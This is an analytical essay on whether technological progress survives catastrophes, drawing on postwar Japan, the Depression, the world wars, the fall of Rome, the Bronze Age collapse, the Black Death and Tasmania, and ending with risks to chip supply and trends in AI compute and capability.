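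Davis and Weinstein tested whether cities that lost more people to the bombing grew faster afterwards. If the losses were permanent, they would have no connection to later growth. If cities recovered fully, each percentage point of lost growth would lead to an extra point later. They estimated 1.05 extra points by 1960, which amounts to complete recovery. After allowing for how fast each city had been growing before the war, they estimated 0.76 points by 1960 and 1.03 by 1965, which means the typical city regained its former relative size within 20 years.

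Even Hiroshima returned to its prewar growth trend, though the atomic bomb killed more than a fifth of its people and destroyed over two thirds of its built-up area. According to *The Economic Dynamics of City Structure*, the ruined centre was again the city's main economic hub within five years, and the site's natural advantages do not explain this. People may have returned to the centre because they expected everyone else to. *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure* (Davis and Weinstein, 2004) found that bombed cities typically regained their share of manufacturing as well as their population.

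These results concern each city's share of the national population. If bombers had destroyed half of every city in Japan, the shares would not have changed, and the method would have detected no shock. In the 144 cities with casualties, deaths averaged about 1 per cent of the population, and most of the fall in population came from refugees who could later go home. The study shows that people return to a damaged city when the rest of the country still functions.

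### What the survivors had to work with

Japan and Germany kept most of their people through the Second World War. The war killed about 4 per cent of Japan's population and less than a tenth of Germany's, and millions of Germans expelled from eastern Europe added to the West German workforce. Engineers, machinists and managers could return to their trades. Much of Germany's industrial machinery had also survived under the rubble. Solow's model predicts a quick rebound when an economy loses capital but keeps its knowledge.

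Institutions also survived or were quickly replaced. Schools, courts, local governments and large companies kept operating under Allied occupation. In West Germany, a new currency in 1948 gave shopkeepers a reason to put goods back on the shelves.

Foreign aid was small compared with the size of the recovery. American grants under the Marshall Plan came to a few per cent of the recipients' income. Japan's worst-hit cities grew by between 55 and 96 per cent from 1947 to 1960, and Davis and Weinstein attribute less than one percentage point of that growth to government reconstruction money. But even modest aid may be vital to a country short of food and fuel, because its factories cannot run until the workers eat. Aid that arrives as dollars can also matter more than its share of income suggests, because it pays for machinery that the country cannot make itself.

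Recovering economies perhaps benefited most from having an undamaged technological leader to learn from. In 1953, the company that later became Sony licensed the transistor from the American firm Western Electric, and within two years it was selling transistor radios. Its engineers did a great deal of original work, but they did not have to invent the transistor or wait for Japan to develop the industry that had produced it.

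A worldwide catastrophe would probably leave only some of the conditions that helped Japan recover. If it killed a few per cent of people, most skills would survive, as they did in Japan. Institutions might hold in some countries and fail in others. But no outside economy could send food and machinery, and no one would have newer technology for the survivors to license. Even the world wars did not come close to that. In Nakamura and colleagues' model, only 62 per cent of countries enter a disaster when a "world disaster" begins, and the others can go on trading and lending. Postwar Japan's growth rates are a poor guide to how fast a ruined world would rebuild, because much of that growth came from copying foreign technology.

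### What output reveals about technology

Output is also an imperfect measure of the technological progress Kurzweil cares about. It also depends on how many people work and how much equipment they have, and a slump can do lasting harm to those without harming technology. Furlanetto, Lepetit and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Hysteresis Effects*, isolated American recessions in which a fall in demand permanently reduced output. Employment and investment stayed lower, mainly because some people remained out of work for a long time or stopped looking. Output per worker hardly changed, though this could hide some damage to technology, because the recessions hit the least productive workers hardest, which tends to raise the average among those who keep their jobs. Still, a country can permanently lose several per cent of its output while its best methods go on improving.

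In the decade after 2008, output in rich countries stayed below its old trend, while the price of computation kept falling rapidly until the mid-2010s, according to Coyle and Hampton's figures. Kurzweil was wrong to say that economies always return to their old path, but his claim about computing does not depend on it.

An economy can return to its old level by putting idle people and machines back to work, or by borrowing methods from abroad, without anyone advancing the technological frontier. West Germany's recovery is therefore weak evidence about whether the war set back research worldwide.

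Economic output still affects computing because it funds it. In Kurzweil's second model, which includes the resources devoted to computing, a lasting cut in those resources gradually delays progress. If they fell by 14 per cent, the average permanent loss in the disasters Nakamura and colleagues studied, and then went back to doubling every 20 years, the delay would grow towards a little over four years.

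## What did the world wars and the Depression do to science and invention?

The Depression cut American output by about a quarter, yet American firms kept hiring scientists even in the worst years. During the world wars, scientists lost touch with foreign colleagues and many lost their posts, while governments paid for radar, penicillin and early electronic computers. These shocks changed who did research, where they worked and what they studied, but there is little sign that they slowed the world's research overall for long. However, the damage lasted where science lost people, and the wartime stimulus depended on conditions that a global catastrophe could remove.

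### American technology in the 1930s

The economic historian Alexander Field has argued that technology in the United States advanced faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period in the country's history. *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) measures this advance by total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantity of labour and capital does not explain.

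The result depends on where the period ends. John Kendrick, who compiled the data, had compared 1929 with 1937 and found slower productivity growth than in the 1920s. But 14 per cent of American workers were still unemployed in 1937, and productivity tends to look poor when factories run below capacity. Field measured to 1941, when unemployment had fallen to just under 10 per cent. War production can hardly explain these gains, because by the end of 1941 the government had made only 2.5 per cent of its military expenditures for 1941 to 1945.

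Field gives several reasons for the progress. Factories finished replacing overhead shafts and belts with small electric motors, chemists developed nylon and other new materials, and governments built roads, bridges and airports. Firms also invested in research. Manufacturers employed 6,274 research staff in 1927, 10,918 in 1933 and 27,777 in 1940, according to Field (2026), in *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*. That is growth of about 12 per cent a year. In economists' equations for technological growth, a slump delays technology if it reduces research effort, and by this count the Depression did not reduce it.

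He thinks the advances in chemicals, aviation and long-distance communication would have come without the Depression, and that their timing was partly luck. The railways are an exception. With little money for new equipment, managers looked for ways to get more from the tracks and trains they had. Railway productivity grew by 2.9 per cent a year, compared with 1.6 per cent in the 1920s.

Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017), in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, dispute the ranking. Kendrick had allowed for people moving into better-paid occupations, but he treated an hour of a clerk's work in 1941 as equal to an hour in 1929, although the later clerk had probably spent longer at school. High school enrolment among Americans aged 14 to 17 rose from 11 per cent in 1900 to 68 per cent by 1938. Once Bakker and colleagues counted this schooling as an improvement in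 labour, they had less growth left to attribute to technology. They also measured the services of capital in more detail.

| Period | Annual growth in Kendrick's data, as Field uses them | Annual growth according to Bakker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1919–29 | 1.97% | – |
| 1929–41 | 2.27% | 1.86% |
| 1941–48 | 1.51% | – |
| 1948–60 | – | 1.98% |
| 1960–73 | – | 2.21% |

The figures are for total factor productivity in the private economy, and those after 1948 come from official statistics. Field later raised his estimate for the 1930s because the economy still had unused capacity in 1941, and his correction would restore the decade to first place. Bakker and colleagues reject the correction because wages and prices were already rising fast. Hourly earnings in manufacturing rose by more than 10 per cent in 1941, which is hard to reconcile with an economy well short of its capacity.

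The Depression decade therefore probably ranks third in the table, which still supports Kurzweil on the point relevant here. Even at 1.86 per cent a year, productivity rose by a quarter in twelve years, and Bakker and colleagues found no faster growth in any earlier period back to 1899.

But productivity reflects the methods firms use, which can improve for years after the flow of new ideas has slowed. Field accepts that the 1930s drew on earlier inventions but argues that the decade also added new ones, citing counts of major innovations that peak in the 1930s. Nobody can say how fast technology would have advanced without the Depression.

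### Independent inventors and large firms

The patent record is more mixed. In the 1920s, independent American inventors filed about 227,000 patents and American firms filed 156,000. In the 1930s, the independent inventors' total fell to 133,000 while the firms' total rose to 172,000, leaving the combined total a fifth lower.

Some of this shift would have happened anyway, because technology was becoming more complex and expensive to develop. To isolate the effect of the crisis, *Financial Disruptions and the Organization of Innovation* (Babina, Bernstein and Mezzanotti, 2022) compares counties where at least one bank suspended business between 1930 and 1933 with other counties in the same state. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1930. Afterwards, independent patenting fell 13 per cent further in the counties with bank failures, and some of that gap remained for the next 70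 years.

Independent inventors rarely borrowed from banks. They relied on wealthy people nearby, who lost money when the local economy failed and often heard about promising inventions through their bankers. Babina and colleagues got similar results when they measured the crisis by falling land prices, but not when they used unemployment or retail sales. This suggests that inventors suffered mainly from a shortage of capital and less from a shortage of customers.

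Large firms made up for part of the decline by patenting more in the damaged counties. Part of that increase came from young and inexperienced inventors, who had the most trouble working alone. In Chicago, which had the highest rate of bank failures of any American city, patents by independent inventors fell by 47 per cent, while firms' patents fell by only 9 per cent.

The lost patents also seem to have been less important than average. *Crisis Innovation*, an earlier draft by Babina and colleagues, found no observable change in how often later patents cited those from the affected areas, even though there were fewer to cite. Chicago's patents from the 1930s collected 34 per cent more later citations than those from the 1920s. Some of that rise may be due to better citation records after 1947, when the 1930s patents were still fairly new.

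These findings fit with Field's. Invention moved into corporate laboratories, and the laboratories did well. This was possible because firms such as DuPont and General Electric were still solvent and had room for more inventors. A catastrophe that also ruined the large firms would leave inventors with nowhere to go. The 70-year gap also suggests that a local network of inventors and backers may not re-form once it breaks up.

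### Scientists cut off by the First World War

The First World War divided the world's scientists into two camps. Foreign journals arrived very late, organisers cancelled international conferences, and Allied scientists lost contact with German researchers, who had won more than 40 per cent of the Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry before the war. The division continued after the fighting ended because Allied scientists boycotted their German and Austrian colleagues.

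Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the effects using papers from 160 leading journals. The share of scientists' citations that went to recent enemy work fell by about 85 per cent relative to work from their own country. Most likely, they did not know about the new work. If they had been leaving out enemy research on purpose, they should also have stopped citing enemy papers from before the war, but citations to those did not fall in the same way.

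Biochemists in the United States had relied on the best research from the opposing camp in the First World War, while American biologists had relied more on research done at home. After 1914, the biochemists' output of papers fell by about 30 per cent compared with the biologists'. Across all the fields and countries in the study, scientists who had depended on enemy research also produced less work that earned a Nobel nomination and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents. One example of such a term is "magnetron", which appears in patents more than 9,600 times.

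The result could also be explained by the war disrupting some fields more than others. To test this, Iaria and colleagues left out the chemists, who had done the most weapons work, and allowed each field within each camp to vary in its own way over time. The result held. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who depended on foreign research had not died in unusual numbers. The method can't measure a loss that affected all scientists equally, so the 30 per cent, which is a difference between two groups, may understate the war's full damage to science.

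Scientists still had almost all the knowledge of 1914, but they fell behind because they missed the newest findings. In absolute terms, output fell 5 to 15 times as much among the more productive half of scientists as among the rest. Growth equations are usually written as if everyone could use an idea as soon as it exists. But a catastrophe that cut communications for ten years could slow science even if it killed no scientists and destroyed no books. Today, though, a surviving internet link would do much of what the journals did then.

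Some knowledge also crossed between the camps because of the war. The United States let its firms use German patents under compulsory licences, and Iaria and colleagues cite research by Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena linking this to more patenting by American inventors in the 1930s. That helped the United States catch up in fields where Germany led, but it could not have helped a country that was already ahead.

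### Dismissed scientists and bombed laboratories

The Nazi government began dismissing Jewish and politically unwelcome scientists from German universities in 1933, and Allied bombers destroyed many university buildings during the Second World War. Some departments lost a large share of their staff while others lost few or none, and the bomb damage was just as uneven. Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, used these differences to compare how losing people and losing buildings affect a department's research.

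Losing 10 per cent of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely output normally varies), while losing 10 per cent of its buildings to bombing lowered it by 0.05. The loss of scientists therefore did about four times as much harm at first, and its effect lasted, while the effect of the bombing faded. Waldinger also found that the dismissal of star scientists did far more damage than the average dismissal.

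A university can rebuild a laboratory in a few years if it has the money, and the West German economy recovered quickly. Replacing a leading scientist takes longer. Leading scientists train students and attract good colleagues, so a department that loses them also loses future researchers. This agrees with the growth models, in which losing researchers does more lasting harm than losing machines.

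A pandemic that killed a tenth of all scientists would therefore probably do more lasting harm to research than bombing that destroyed a tenth of the laboratories but spared the staff. The pandemic might also be worse than the dismissals in one respect. Many of the dismissed scientists emigrated and carried on working in Britain or the United States, so other countries gained part of what Germany lost.

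The four-to-one ratio may not hold today. A physics department in the 1930s needed far less equipment than one that uses a particle accelerator, and a chip laboratory depends on machines that only a few suppliers can make. The damaged universities could also buy replacements from a recovering industry. If a disaster destroyed both the equipment and its makers, the physical losses might last as long as the human ones.

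### The war and the first electronic computers

American research on radar, medicines and many other technologies expanded during the Second World War because the federal government paid for it, mostly through contracts with universities and companies. The economists Daniel Gross and Bhaven Sampat found that places and technologies that received more of this money went on producing more patents for decades than those that received less. As with the counties in the Depression, a comparison between places shows that invention shifted towards the money but is weaker evidence that the country's total invention rose. Still, the lasting effect suggests that a burst of spending can establish a centre of research that survives the emergency.

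Computing is the case closest to Kurzweil's claim. British Post Office engineers built Colossus to help read German teleprinter messages, and the American army paid the University of Pennsylvania for ENIAC because it needed firing tables for its guns. Few firms at the time would have paid for a machine containing thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes, but the military could ignore the price because a delay might lead to more deaths.

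Wartime secrecy can cancel much of the benefit of wartime spending, and it made Colossus less influential than ENIAC. The British government kept Colossus secret until the 1970s and had most of the machines broken up, so its builders could use what they had learned but could not publish it. ENIAC was finished after the fighting ended and did little for the war, but the army let its designers talk about their work. Their plans for a successor circulated widely, and the British computer EDSAC followed them.

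Electronic calculation also had a peacetime origin. In 1939, at Iowa State College, the physicist John Atanasoff and his student Clifford Berry began building a vacuum-tube machine for solving equations. John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's designers, went to see it in 1941. Atanasoff left for a navy laboratory in 1942 and never completed the machine. The war ended his project, though it also funded ENIAC, which was much larger. Atanasoff's machine is further evidence that the war hastened the break in Nordhaus's data but was not its main cause.

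### Did mobilisation raise productivity?

Many economists have believed that war production advanced American industry in general, as ENIAC advanced computing. Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, has argued that firms under pressure to produce learned to get more from their workers and machines, and kept this knowledge after the war. He also stresses the factories and machine tools that the government paid for and then sold to private companies.

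Labour productivity in making airframes rose by 160 per cent between early 1942 and late 1944, and shipyards took only ten months to halve the hours needed to build a Victory cargo ship. Experiments with war-production records have confirmed that costs fall with experience. But Field reports that output per hour across all the munitions industries rose by only about 25 per cent from 1939 to 1944, and that in the rest of industry it fell in 1942 and 1943.

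In his later work, Field goes further and calls the war a detour. By his account, productivity across manufacturing fell sharply between 1941 and 1945. Firms that knew how to make cars and refrigerators had to learn to make bombers and tanks instead. They learned quickly, but most of what they learned applied to products that nobody ordered after 1945. Shortages also hurt productivity. Japan's conquests cut the United States off from 97 per cent of its natural rubber, German submarines stopped the tankers that supplied the East Coast, and companies hoarded scarce parts.

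Field's argument is stronger, at least for the private economy as a whole. Gordon's published growth rates cover 1928 to 1950 as a single period, so they cannot separate the war from the Depression. Kendrick's annual data show growth falling from 2.27 per cent a year before 1941 to 1.51 per cent between 1941 and 1948. Better schooling doesn't account for the fall, because growth is still slower in the war years and their aftermath even if we apply Bakker and colleagues' correction for schooling only to the earlier period, which biases the comparison against Field.

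Growth continued at 1.5 per cent, though, and large gains in a few technologies can be obscured in these averages. The war could well have slowed American technology in general while speeding up computing, radar and aviation. Consistent with this, industrial research employment grew more slowly during the war than in the 1930s, and federal spending on non-defence research fell substantially. The war's effect on a given technology depended largely on whether the armed forces wanted it.

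### Conditions for a stimulus

Wartime research needed a state that could collect taxes, sign contracts and pay scientists for work that might fail. The British and American governments could do this throughout the war. A nuclear war might destroy the governments of the countries that do most of the world's research, and private investors would be unlikely to replace their funding. The Depression, a far milder shock, drove away many of the people who backed inventors.

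Spare capacity also helped. Almost 15 per cent of American workers were unemployed in 1940, so the government could at first expand arms production without taking many people from other work. By the middle of 1943 labour was scarce, and civilian industries had already lost skilled workers and managers to the war effort. A global catastrophe might leave millions of people idle but no spare capacity, because workers can't make much without fuel, parts and food. The United States overcame its rubber shortage by building synthetic rubber plants, which it could do only because it had a large chemical industry that had advanced rapidly in the 1930s.

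American laboratories and factories were also safe from attack. Research didn't require complete safety, since British engineers built Colossus within range of German bombers. But Britain could buy American equipment and food, and its own laboratories mostly survived. A catastrophe that struck every industrial region would leave no safe region to do the research or supply the researchers.

The motive to spend on research would probably survive best, but the money might go to different fields. Governments paid for electronic computers because they needed to break codes and aim shells. After a disaster that ruined harvests or spread a new disease, they would have more reason to spend what they had on crops and medicine. Computing would then have to compete for engineers and electricity, as the telephone industry did in the 1940s, when its productivity growth fell from 2 per cent a year to about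 0.5 per cent.

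## Has technology been lost on a large scale before?

After the wars and depressions of the twentieth century, every industrial country still knew how to make what it had made before, but some earlier societies lost technologies. Greece lost writing for about four centuries after 1200 BCE, and people in parts of western Europe stopped making bricks, roof tiles and good pottery after the Roman Empire broke up. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europeans in the fourteenth century, but Europe lost no major technology. The share of people who die is therefore a poor guide to whether a society will lose technology. It seems to matter more whether the governments, trade routes and customers that support a technology survive.

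### Roman mining and the Greenland ice

The Romans got much of their silver by roasting and smelting lead ore at sites such as Rio Tinto in Spain. Wind carried a little of the lead from the furnaces as far as Greenland, where snow buried it. *Lead pollution recorded in Greenland ice indicates European emissions tracked plagues, wars* (McConnell, Wilson and colleagues, 2018) uses this lead to estimate European emissions from 1100 BCE to 800 CE. The study had about twelve samples for each year of the Roman period, dated to within a year or two. Historians had previously relied on 18 samples for the whole 1,900 years, which seemed to show that the Republic had mined more than the Empire.

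In the new record, emissions at the height of the Empire were nearly four times as high as in the last decades of the Republic. They plunged when the Antonine plague, probably smallpox, broke out in 165, and reached their lowest point amid the political crisis and second great epidemic of the third century. The first major recovery came only around 750, almost 600 years after the plague, when mining resumed in France and England.

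The Greenland lead record is a limited measure of technology because it tracks silver output, which may have fallen with demand even though miners still knew how to smelt. During the third century, the Roman state cut the silver in its main coin to under 4 per cent, and it then switched to a currency mostly of gold and copper. The record also reflects some mines more strongly than others. Lead from the Sauerland, east of the Rhine, reached Greenland up to five times as readily as lead from southern Spain, so when Rome abandoned the Sauerland in 9 CE, lead levels in the ice probably fell by more than production did.

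Emissions collapsed three centuries before the last western emperor lost his throne in 476, so the end of the western state cannot explain most of the decline.

Peat bogs provide a second record. *Rise and spread of lead-silver metallurgy deciphered from peatland archives* (Delile, Dendievel and colleagues, 2026) compared lead from 19 European peat records with about 7,000 ore analyses and counted how many ores matched each peat sample. The average number of matches is a rough index of how much lead from mining was in the air.

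| Period | Dates | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Bronze Age | 2200–800 BCE | 58 |
| Iron Age | 800–50 BCE | 51 |
| Early Roman | 50 BCE–250 CE | 122 |
| Late Roman | 250–500 | 63 |
| Early Middle Ages | 500–1000 | 42 |
| High Middle Ages | 1000–1300 | 91 |
| Late Middle Ages | 1300–1500 | 130 |

The index fell by about two thirds between the Early Roman period and the Early Middle Ages, to below its pre-Roman level. Records with finer dating show that lead pollution returned to its Roman level around 1200, about a thousand years after the Antonine plague.

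But Delile and colleagues describe the Roman contraction as "neither uniform nor abrupt". Large, centrally controlled mines gradually declined, while smaller, more local operations carried on, mostly in districts that people had mined before. This looks more like a loss of scale than a loss of knowledge. Some techniques probably disappeared too, since people digging near the surface didn't need the large water wheels that the Romans had used to drain deep mines.

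### Pottery, roofs and ships

The archaeologist Bryan Ward-Perkins made the best-known case for a material collapse in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005). Roman potters had made hard, smooth tableware in huge quantities, and merchants sold it to ordinary farmers hundreds of miles away. After imperial rule ended in Britain in the early fifth century, potters there gave up the wheel, builders stopped working in brick and mortared stone, and coins dropped out of everyday use. Ward-Perkins argued that the British economy became simpler than it had been before the Romans came. He blamed specialisation, because households that bought their pots from distant workshops had no skilled local potters to turn to when the trade stopped.

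Shipwrecks also suggest a decline. Archaeologists have found far more Mediterranean wrecks from the two centuries on either side of the year 1 than from the early Middle Ages. But this difference probably exaggerates how much sea trade shrank, because divers often spot ancient wrecks by their heaps of clay jars, and merchants later shipped more of their goods in barrels, which rot.

Since Peter Brown's *The World of Late Antiquity* (1971), many historians have described the end of the western Roman Empire as a gradual transformation rather than a collapse, with Christianity, Latin learning and parts of Roman law continuing under new kings. They and the historians who describe a collapse are partly discussing different things, since Latin learning could survive in a town where nobody knew how to build an aqueduct.

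Chris Wickham, a historian of the early Middle Ages, has an explanation that fits much of the evidence on both sides. As the new kingdoms stopped collecting the Roman land tax, governments no longer moved grain and money over long distances, landowners became poorer, and demand for mass-produced goods fell. The effects were severe in Britain and much milder in Syria and Egypt, where Roman industries continued into the seventh century. Ward-Perkins has the stronger case on technology in the western provinces, though it fits some of them much better than others.

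Estimates of when the West recovered depend on the indicator used. In *The Measure of Civilization* (Princeton University Press), the historian Ian Morris scores Eastern and Western societies over 15,000 years on a single index that combines energy use, the size of the largest city, information technology and military power. He estimates that the West's score did not return to its Roman peak until around 1700, five centuries after lead pollution did.

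Part of that gap comes from the index itself. Rome had perhaps a million inhabitants at its height, and no western European city matched it until about 1800, but a society with many medium-sized towns may be just as capable as one with a giant capital. Medieval Europeans had mechanical clocks, spectacles and, from the 1450s, printing presses, all of which the Romans lacked. They had passed the Romans in many techniques well before 1700, even if they had not yet matched the scale of Roman organisation.

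### The end of the Bronze Age

Around 1200 BCE, the Hittite Empire in what is now Turkey, the palaces of Mycenaean Greece and several trading cities on the Syrian coast all fell within a few decades. Archaeologists still dispute the causes, which may include drought, earthquakes, raids and the failure of trade.

Writing was the clearest technological loss. Palace scribes in Greece had used a script called Linear B, but almost no Greek writing survives from the four centuries or so after it fell out of use. The Greeks then adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

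Linear B was easy to lose because few people used it. The surviving tablets mostly list the palaces' stores, workers and taxes. After the palaces burned, nobody needed such lists, so there was no reason to train new scribes. This resembles the economic model in which techniques disappear when demand falls too low to cover their fixed costs.

Metalworking seems to have survived better. The peat index falls only from 58 to 51 between the Bronze Age and the Iron Age, but this is weak evidence because its Bronze Age runs to 800 BCE and so includes the collapse and the four centuries after it. The Greenland ice shows emissions rising by about 1000 BCE, as the Phoenicians expanded into the western Mediterranean. Smiths around the eastern Mediterranean also began working iron in these centuries, so the region gained an important technology during a period when Greece lacked another.

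### Who loses when a state collapses?

Luke Kemp, a researcher on catastrophic risk, argues in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that collapses like these hurt rulers most. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he blames out-of-control oligarchies for the breakdown of "Goliaths", his name for societies built on domination. The Tyee's review (2025) gives the end of the Bronze Age as one of his examples of a collapse after which life was often better for ordinary people, and it describes the loss of writing as a loss of control over information.

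Peace Magazine's review (2026) describes Kemp's book as an ambitious synthesis covering more than 300 states, but notes that, as Kemp is aware, 99.99 per cent of the people who lived in the millennia it covers are missing from the historical record. This makes it hard to check how ordinary people fared. Skeletons suggest that people in parts of western Europe were taller after Roman rule than under it. But if the population had fallen, the survivors may have eaten better partly because they had more land each.

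Ward-Perkins's evidence counts against Kemp on one point, because ordinary households also lost cheap pots and tiled roofs. A farmer could well have been better fed but worse housed. But if Kemp is broadly right, welfare can rise while technology declines. When farmers stopped handing over part of their harvest, they stopped feeding the scribes, engineers and masons whose skills disappeared.

### Why the Black Death was different

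The Black Death reached Europe in 1347, and the population did not recover until about 1500, according to figures in *Recovery from multi‐millennial natural coastal hypoxia in the Stockholm Archipelago, Baltic Sea*, a study of seabed sediments that discusses the region's history. Most estimates put the death toll from the Antonine plague below a third of the population. If technological loss depended on the number of deaths, Europe should have lost more technology in the fourteenth century than in the second.

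Mining did decline. Popular Science's *Arctic lead pollution can tell us a lot about medieval economies* reports that lead emissions plummeted during the cold weather and crop failures that began around 1300, and fell further during the Black Death. But Delile and colleagues date the revival of mining to the middle of the fifteenth century, when the population was still below its old level. Mining was therefore recovering about a hundred years after the Black Death, compared with almost six hundred after the Antonine plague. McConnell and colleagues take the lasting Roman decline as a sign that Roman society was not very resilient.

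The Black Death ended some projects for good. Siena, for example, abandoned an enormous extension to its cathedral. But Europe was still advancing while it had fewer people than before the plague. By 1436, builders in Florence had finished the largest masonry dome in the world, and within another twenty years Johannes Gutenberg was printing books in Mainz.

Several differences probably explain this. The plague killed people but left their fields, mills and tools. Each survivor had more of these, and in much of western Europe wages rose, so spending on ordinary goods fell by less than the population did. About two thirds of the people also survived, which left most towns with at least some smiths and masons who could train apprentices.

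Politics may have mattered as much. Late medieval Europe had hundreds of princes and self-governing cities, so a craftsman or miner whose employer failed could look for another. Many of the largest Roman mines depended on a single state, which went through war and political chaos from 235 to 284, as well as the second epidemic.

The Black Death is less reassuring about technologies that need a very large market, because most medieval techniques required only a workshop and customers in one town. Mass-produced Roman pottery needed buyers across whole provinces, and it did much worse when trade shrank.

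### Small populations and difficult skills

Some researchers think that a society can keep only as many difficult skills as its population allows. In 1993, the economist Michael Kremer tested a related idea from his growth model, that larger populations invent more, on regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If the idea is right, technology should have advanced furthest in the largest region and least in the smallest. By about 1500, the regions roughly fitted this pattern. Eurasia and Africa together had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then Australia, then Tasmania. On Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, people had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and they also differed in their crops, animals and climates.

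Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, studied Tasmania as a case of lost skills. The sea cut the island off about ten thousand years before Europeans arrived. By the time they came, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tool, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had hundreds more. At one site, Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none from the past 3,500 years. Henrich thinks Tasmanians probably also lost warm clothing and fishing. They either lost or never developed nets, barbed spears and boomerangs.

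In Henrich's model, each learner copies the most skilled person in a group of N people. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few are better by luck, and a large group produces more of these. Average skill changes in each generation by

Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here α is how far a typical copy falls short of the original, and β is how widely copies vary. Skill improves only if the number of learners, N, is above e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill whose α is seven times its β needs about 620 learners, and a harder skill, whose α is eight times its β, needs about 1,700. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had around 800 learners for a given skill, so Tasmanians would have kept the easier skill and slowly lost the harder one. This could explain why their stone tools improved somewhat while their bone tools disappeared.

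Other archaeologists had suggested that the Tasmanians gave these things up for good reasons. Seals may have been a better source of food than fish, for example, and grease on the skin may have kept them warmer than clothing. Henrich replies that people in Tierra del Fuego, which is further south and similarly cold and windy, used bone tools, fishing nets and sewn clothing. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and stayed in contact with larger groups to their north.

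A more damaging criticism is that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, according to Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*. People made bone points by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface, which is easier than making the woven baskets and seaworthy bark canoes that Tasmanians still produced. If the cause had been a shortage of skilled people to copy, Tasmanians should have stopped making canoes first.

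The model also depends on how people learn. In many small societies, children learn mostly from their parents, and if they learned only from them, population size would make no difference. Henrich shows that the threshold stays the same if learners copy the best person only some of the time, although skills then change more slowly. Researchers disagree about how often people copy the best person. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) found that the model largely held up under more cautious assumptions, but four years later he and his co-authors rejected it. They saw no evidence that any ancient population learned by copying its most skilled member, and argued that more realistic patterns, such as learning from parents, give no robust link between population size and complexity. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and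 Houkes (2014) found that population size matters much less if complexity is defined by how much a technology's parts depend on one another.

Direct tests mostly count against the theory. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population with at least one other possible cause, such as environmental risk, and only two linked larger populations to more complex technology. *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* reports an experiment in which participants made paper planes. Designs improved from one group to the next when each person could copy one earlier plane, but not when they could copy two or four. The extra designs may have been too much to remember.

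Population size alone is therefore a doubtful explanation for the Tasmanian losses. Isolation is a safer explanation for why the losses lasted, because nobody from outside could reintroduce what the islanders had given up. If the model describes some skills, it would apply today mainly to small groups of specialists. By the same formula, a craft with 1,000 practitioners can sustain a skill with an α/β of up to 7.5, while one with 100 can sustain only up to 5.2. Manuals and formal training would lower α, which would offset part of the loss.

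### Other regions as a safeguard

Apart from Tasmania's, the losses described here were regional, and people elsewhere either kept the skill or had something better. Greeks learned to write again from Phoenicians. Builders in Constantinople put up the domed church of Hagia Sophia in the 530s, while those in the western provinces were giving up brick and mortar. Scholars in Baghdad later translated and extended Greek mathematics and medicine that hardly anyone in western Europe could read. Chinese craftsmen developed printing, gunpowder and the magnetic compass. On Morris's index, the East overtook the West in the sixth century.

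A chart of the best technology anywhere in the world would therefore barely show Rome's fall. Kurzweil's chart of computing likewise kept rising after the war ended Germany's contribution.

This protection was real, but it developed slowly. Papermaking took roughly a thousand years to spread from China to Spain. It is also hard to tell how well the protection worked, because progress before modern times was so gradual that a lost century would barely show in a record of the whole world.

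The protection that comes from having many regions also depends on their failing separately. As an invented example, if five regions each have a 10 per cent chance of collapsing in a given century, and the risks are independent, the chance that all five collapse in the same century is 1 in 100,000. If there is also a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would bring down all five together, the chance of losing them all rises to about 1 per cent, a thousand times higher.

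A single connected world economy both lowers and raises the risk of losing technology. Ideas spread much faster, and more places hold copies of any design. A Japanese firm, for example, licensed the American transistor within a few years of its invention. But trade and travel also spread damage. The Black Death travelled to Europe along trade routes, and the states that fell around 1200 BCE had relied on one another for trade, including the tin they needed to make bronze.

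Trade also encourages regions to specialise, as it did in Roman Britain. A region today may have written instructions for a product but no firm that can make the parts. In the past, the survivors of a regional collapse could eventually learn from neighbours who had kept the technology working. If every region makes only some of the parts, a collapse in one could stop production in all, and no neighbour would have the whole technology to pass on.

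## What could interrupt progress in computing and AI today?

Advanced chips are an extreme case of regional specialisation. No country can make them alone, and at several steps one firm or one small area does nearly all the work. Supply shocks since 2011 have had little visible effect on total chip output, but none stopped the leading factories for long, as a war over Taiwan probably would. Existing chips would still run for years after such a war, and better algorithms could keep AI advancing on them, though much more slowly than now.

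### How much of the growth comes from spending?

Forecasts of rapid AI progress rely on a few trends. Most of the rates in the table come from *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. The time horizon comes from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. The last column gives a rough estimate of how fast each trend would continue if spending stopped rising.

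| Trend | Recent rate | Rate with flat spending |
|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49-fold a year since 2023 | About the same at first |
| Computing power of AI chips sold | 2.5-fold a year since 2024 | About 1.5-fold a year |
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5-fold a year since 2020 | About 1.4-fold a year |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Roughly 3-fold a year | Probably slower |
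| Epoch Capabilities Index | 14 points a year since September 2024 | Probably slower |
| Time horizon | Doubling every 131 days since 2023 | Probably slower |

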